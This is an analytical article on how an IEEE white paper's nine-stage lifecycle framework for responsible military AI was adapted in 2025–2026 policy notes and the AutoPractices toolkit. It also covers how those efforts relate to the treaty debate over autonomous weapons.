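The framework is a white paper, so armed forces can ignore its nine stages without breaking any IEEE rule, and manufacturers cannot obtain a certificate for following them. A defence ministry could make the stages binding by writing them into its own procurement rules. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, was able to adopt Human Readiness Levels as a finished standard. Conn and Bode recommend that others adopt the framework and speak of "standardising" new models of this kind, but IEEE SA's page for the white paper lists no standards from the group and no authorised project to develop one.

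It is unclear whether the group still meets. Bode was still co-chair in April 2024, according to the author note in Bode and Nadibaidze (2024), in *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*. By January 2025, three months after the white paper came out, her biography in Bode described the role in the past tense. HCSS and GESDA describe Conn in the present tense as the group's leader, but neither profile is dated. The HCSS profile describes the framework as work in progress, so it was probably written before October 2024. IEEE SA's page lists no standards projects for the group, but this is only weak evidence that it has stopped, because an Industry Connections group can meet without one. The group may well have stopped after publishing the framework, but there is no public announcement that it did and no public record of a later meeting.

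## Uses of the framework in 2025 and 2026

Researchers adapted the framework in two policy notes from May 2025 and a toolkit from January 2026. Conn co-wrote one of the notes and was on the toolkit team, which Bode led.

The notes appeared in a series for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government launched the commission in 2023 at the first REAIM summit, an international meeting in The Hague on military AI, and HCSS runs its secretariat. The British foreign ministry paid for the series, but the authors chose their own topics and did not speak for the commission.

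### A four-stage version for engineers

Zena Assaad and Adam Hepworth found few frameworks for responsible AI with a military focus, and based their own on the research group's. Assaad lectures in engineering at the Australian National University. Hepworth, a lieutenant colonel, directs the Australian Army office that coordinates the introduction of robotic and autonomous systems. They argue that armed forces can manage AI largely through systems engineering, the established practice of designing and running a complex system over its whole life.

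They reduced the nine stages to four (plan, design, develop and deploy) because their interest is technical, while they consider the IEEE framework's focus legal. They kept only three of the five continuing activities: legal evaluation, considering the human, and risk assessment. They do not explain why they dropped the activities on responsibility and testing, but the note includes testing in the develop stage and requires somebody to be responsible for every activity at every stage.

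The shorter version is easier to fit into an engineering project, but it has no stage for procurement, political decisions or retirement. That would make it hard to place an official who buys a drone despite poor test results, or a minister who sends the drone to a conflict it does not suit.

Assaad and Hepworth also set ethics aside. They renamed the activity on legal, ethical and policy concerns, replacing "ethical" with "regulatory" and "concerns" with "requirements". They accept that ethics is essential to responsible military AI, but consider it "too broad and subjective" to define in a technical model. An engineer can check a requirement more easily than a concern, but the law that they kept also depends on judgement, for example in the rule on excessive harm to civilians. The change also means that if no rule forbids a system to select people as targets, nobody who follows the four-stage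 model has to ask whether it should.

Their example is an imaginary command-and-control system that links a commander in the field to drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and crewed vehicles. Before a mission, the commander uses the software to compare courses of action. During the mission, machines and soldiers cross-check each possible threat before a human assessment reaches the commander. The commander verifies the threat, people lead a legal review, and the software proposes actions. If the commander makes no decision, the system does nothing further. After an attack, it sends an autonomous reconnaissance team to check the result.

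At the plan stage, the project team would decide what the system may do and what role the commander has. Where no law or policy exists yet, Assaad and Hepworth suggest technical standards as a stopgap. At the design stage, the team would examine each type of vehicle separately, because rules for aircraft and ground vehicles may conflict once the vehicles work together. It would then test the vehicles alone and as a network, along with the commander and operators. Once the system is in use, the team would assess the risks of each place where it operates and plan for software updates, which are harder to predict than mechanical maintenance.

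Assaad and Hepworth write that the example demonstrates the model's effectiveness, but they did not compare the result with a system developed in another way. The example therefore shows only that someone can fill in the four stages for a plausible system. The rule that silence means no attack is a sound safeguard, but automation bias remains a risk because the commander still chooses among actions the software proposes.

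### Two kinds of database

In the other note, *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) criticise the international debate itself. They observe that people usually classify weapons by munition, means of delivery or purpose. Autonomy is none of these, since designers can add it to almost any weapon. They conclude that states cannot meaningfully consider or regulate autonomous weapons as a class, and should concentrate on particular capabilities, such as navigation or target recognition. Tessier had sat on the 2016 weapons committee.

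To make this possible, they propose two kinds of database, drawing on the research group's framework and on a "chain of responsibility", a model Assaad had developed with Brendan Walker-Munro. Under this model, everyone who deals with a system has a duty to take reasonable care that their own part is safe. After an accident, investigators search the whole lifecycle for whoever breached that duty. The framework itself does not create this duty, which a government would still have to make binding.

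A public international database would describe each capability under four headings: what it is, its intended uses, the programming techniques and the known risks. The developers of each military system would keep a mostly confidential database with eleven headings. The additional seven cover internal components, external components such as networks, and the risks at each of five lifecycle stages: design, procurement, TEVV, training and tactical use.

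Conn and colleagues use facial recognition as their example. In the public entry, they list uses ranging from finding targets to recognising friendly soldiers. The risks include three ways of selecting a victim. A weapon might fire only after confirming a particular person's face. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, might search a public place for that person. Or a weapon might attack everyone with a certain characteristic, such as wearing glasses.

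The entry for an individual system consists largely of questions. Designers have to ask why the weapon should target people instead of facilities, and whether the training data represent different people well enough. Buyers may negotiate changes to the original design, which can introduce vulnerabilities. Testers have to find out whether the system can recognise that a person is wounded or surrendering, and how disguises affect its performance. They also have to ask what a recognition rate of 96 per cent means. If it means that the system correctly rejects 96 per cent of non-targets, the system will still wrongly flag about 400 people in a crowd of 10,000.

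Training has to prepare supervisors for cases in which the software gives a clear result but they have doubts. For tactical use, Conn and colleagues write that a person has to decide before the weapon recognises anyone, which assumes that nothing relevant changes in between. The 2016 committee had the same difficulty with how long a clearance to fire lasts. The developer has to write the assumption down in a database entry, where a tester or lawyer can object to it, but this does not solve the problem.

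The databases would be a fairly weak means of control. Developers and governments could choose whether to contribute to the public database, and outsiders would seldom see the entries for actual weapons. Conn and colleagues do not say who could stop a project because of what an entry contains. Their proposal also has no separate heading for the period before development, although Conn and Bode later described it as one of the two most important stages.

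### Whether states can regulate autonomous weapons as a class

The main proposal for a treaty treats autonomous weapons as a class. Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), wants a treaty that covers every system that selects and attacks targets on the basis of sensor data. States would ban systems that operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people. States would also have to ensure meaningful human control over the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates.

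Conn and colleagues have good arguments against relying on such a broad category. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon also fit some weapons already in service that states consider lawful. A robot that plans its own path is autonomous but hardly controversial. Software that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, yet it may lead to many more civilian deaths. Researchers at SIPRI found this gap in the UN talks, where the working description of an autonomous weapon did not cover decision-support software of the kind Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

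These arguments show that autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger, but they don't show that states cannot regulate the weapons. Human Rights Watch uses the broad category to decide which weapons states must examine, and proposes bans only for narrower groups. States have also banned weapons because of how they work. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines defines them as mines that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Conn and colleagues themselves mention landmines as a class of weapon that states have restricted, and anti-personnel mines as an example of a troubling automated function.

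Conn and colleagues could best reply that the phrase "meaningful human control" raises the same difficulty. A drone may need approval before each attack but show its operator too little to judge the target. An inspector deciding whether the ban applies would have to know what the drone's components do and how they interact, which is the information the confidential database would hold. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would also leave out decision-support software. Human Rights Watch was not answering Conn and colleagues, but its proposal for a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force offers a response. The duty would apply to conduct, whatever equipment is used. It would probably cover an officer who approves a list of targets without examining it, though somebody would still have to decide how much examination is enough.

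Human Rights Watch's objection to weapons that target people is harder for Conn and colleagues to answer, because it does not depend on errors. The organisation argues that a machine violates human dignity when it reduces a person to data such as weight, heat or sound. On this view, the facial recognition weapon would be wrong even if it never misidentified anyone. A developer could record the objection in the database and still build the weapon, whereas a ban would stop the project. The databases and the treaty have different purposes, so a state could adopt both.

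SIPRI's researchers warn that widening the talks to include military decision-support systems could also reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is, which took the delegates years to settle even informally.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the UN group's final text of September 2026 as a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed starting them at the treaty conference in November. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the conference, suggests broad support. On 18 November the ICRC warned that states "must act now" to preserve meaningful human control. Three days later, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*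 (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

The conference decides by consensus, so Human Rights Watch wants negotiations in a forum that votes. The delay strengthens the case for tools that developers can adopt without a treaty, although governments that resist binding rules can also ignore voluntary tools.

### The AutoPractices toolkit

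Bode's AutoPractices project, which ran from June 2024 to December 2025 with European Research Council funding, adopted all nine stages of the IEEE lifecycle. The project's interim report, *Map of Practices* (2025), explains that the team considered the lifecycle the most comprehensive for military problems and more detailed than its predecessors. Bode and Conn had helped develop the lifecycle they were assessing.

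The AutoPractices Project was about "human agency", which it defines as the ability to (1) understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in a given setting, (2) deliberate and choose a suitable action in time, and (3) act in a way that can affect the system's use. For example, an operator who understands a weapon but has only two seconds to react cannot deliberate. The definition is more specific than most accounts of meaningful human control, and the team applies it to designers and buyers as well as operators.

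In all, 49 people took part, with backgrounds in law, technology, the armed forces, politics and ethics, and civil society. The team collected survey answers and interviews between October 2024 and March 2025 and sorted them into eight themes. It then held an online workshop in May 2025 and one in Odense, Denmark, in June. The 21 people who attended the workshops later received a draft of the toolkit for comment.

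Participants at the workshops discussed a scenario by Conn and Bode about a swarm of underwater drones. One decision was whether an operator who recognises a harmless object may teach the swarm to ignore it. This would spare the operator repeated queries, but it would change the swarm's error rate during an operation. Otherwise, the operator could only log the object, and the swarm would learn to ignore it only after another round of testing.

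The toolkit contains 54 sets of practices. Under these practices, officials should limit where, when and against what people may use a system before development begins, and require more human intervention as the risk rises. Developers should record gaps in the training data, so that nobody assumes software trained on one region will work in another. Governments should run their own tests instead of relying on a vendor's claims or an ally's results. During operations, commanders can slow the pace or have several people review a target, and recorders like the black boxes in airliners can preserve evidence of what went wrong. The team acknowledges that armed forces already do many of these things with other equipment.

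The toolkit keeps much more of the framework than the two notes do. The table shows roughly where each stage of the framework appears in the toolkit and how many sets of practices the toolkit has for it.

| Stage in the framework | Assaad and Hepworth's model | Conn and colleagues' system database | AutoPractices Project's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Plan | No separate heading | 11 |
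| Research and development | Design and develop | Own heading | 7 |
| Procurement | No stage | Own heading | 3 |
| TEVV | Part of develop | Own heading | 8 |
| Considering the human | Continuing activity | Heading on training | 7 |
| Political and strategic considerations | No stage | No heading | 3 |
| Command and control at the operational level | Deploy | No heading | 6, shared with tactical employment |
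| Tactical employment | Deploy | Own heading | 6, shared with command and control |
| Review, reuse or retirement | No stage | No heading | 4 |
| Throughout the lifecycle | 3 activities | No heading | 5 |

The project's design limits the conclusions it can support. The team assumed from the start that human agency needs strengthening, so the results are not evidence for this assumption. It selected participants for their expertise and did not publish how many came from each background or how many supported each practice. It sees a consensus in their conclusions, but adds that the toolkit does not necessarily reflect every participant's views. The survey presented the nine stages to every respondent, so answers that fit the stages do not confirm that the research group divided the lifecycle well.

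The team reports no test of whether the practices work, which is the most important gap. To find out whether training about automation bias helps, for example, someone could give trained and untrained crews the same faulty recommendations and count how many each accepts. Until such tests are done, the toolkit is well-organised expert advice. It also assumes that the people who follow it act in good faith.

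### Evidence of wider influence

The same few people did much of this work. Assaad co-wrote both notes, and she and Hepworth took part in the AutoPractices project, as did Denise Garcia, a co-author of the 2021 report. It is unclear whether Assaad, Hepworth or Tessier belonged to the research group. If Assaad and Hepworth did not, their note is the clearest case of outsiders using the framework.

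There is a little evidence that the framework is recognised elsewhere. When the AutoPractices Project asked about useful ways to assess risk, the answers included the "IEEE SA Framework or other IEEE standards", along with NATO's AI strategy and a British defence ministry directive. The questionnaire did not mention IEEE, so at least one participant thought of it unprompted, though that participant may have known the framework's authors.

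The approach also reached an international audience at the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, a month before the white paper came out, though its own authors had prepared the session. Bode's team and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory presented the underwater-drone scenario, whose four steps have the same names as stages in the framework.

Hepworth's post is the closest link to an armed force. He and Assaad do not report that the Australian Army has adopted their model or the original, and neither the other note nor the toolkit describes a ministry, armed force or company applying the nine stages to a real system. It is unclear whether any has done so, whether delegates drew on the framework in the 2026 UN talks, and what IEEE SA has said about military AI since it published the white paper.
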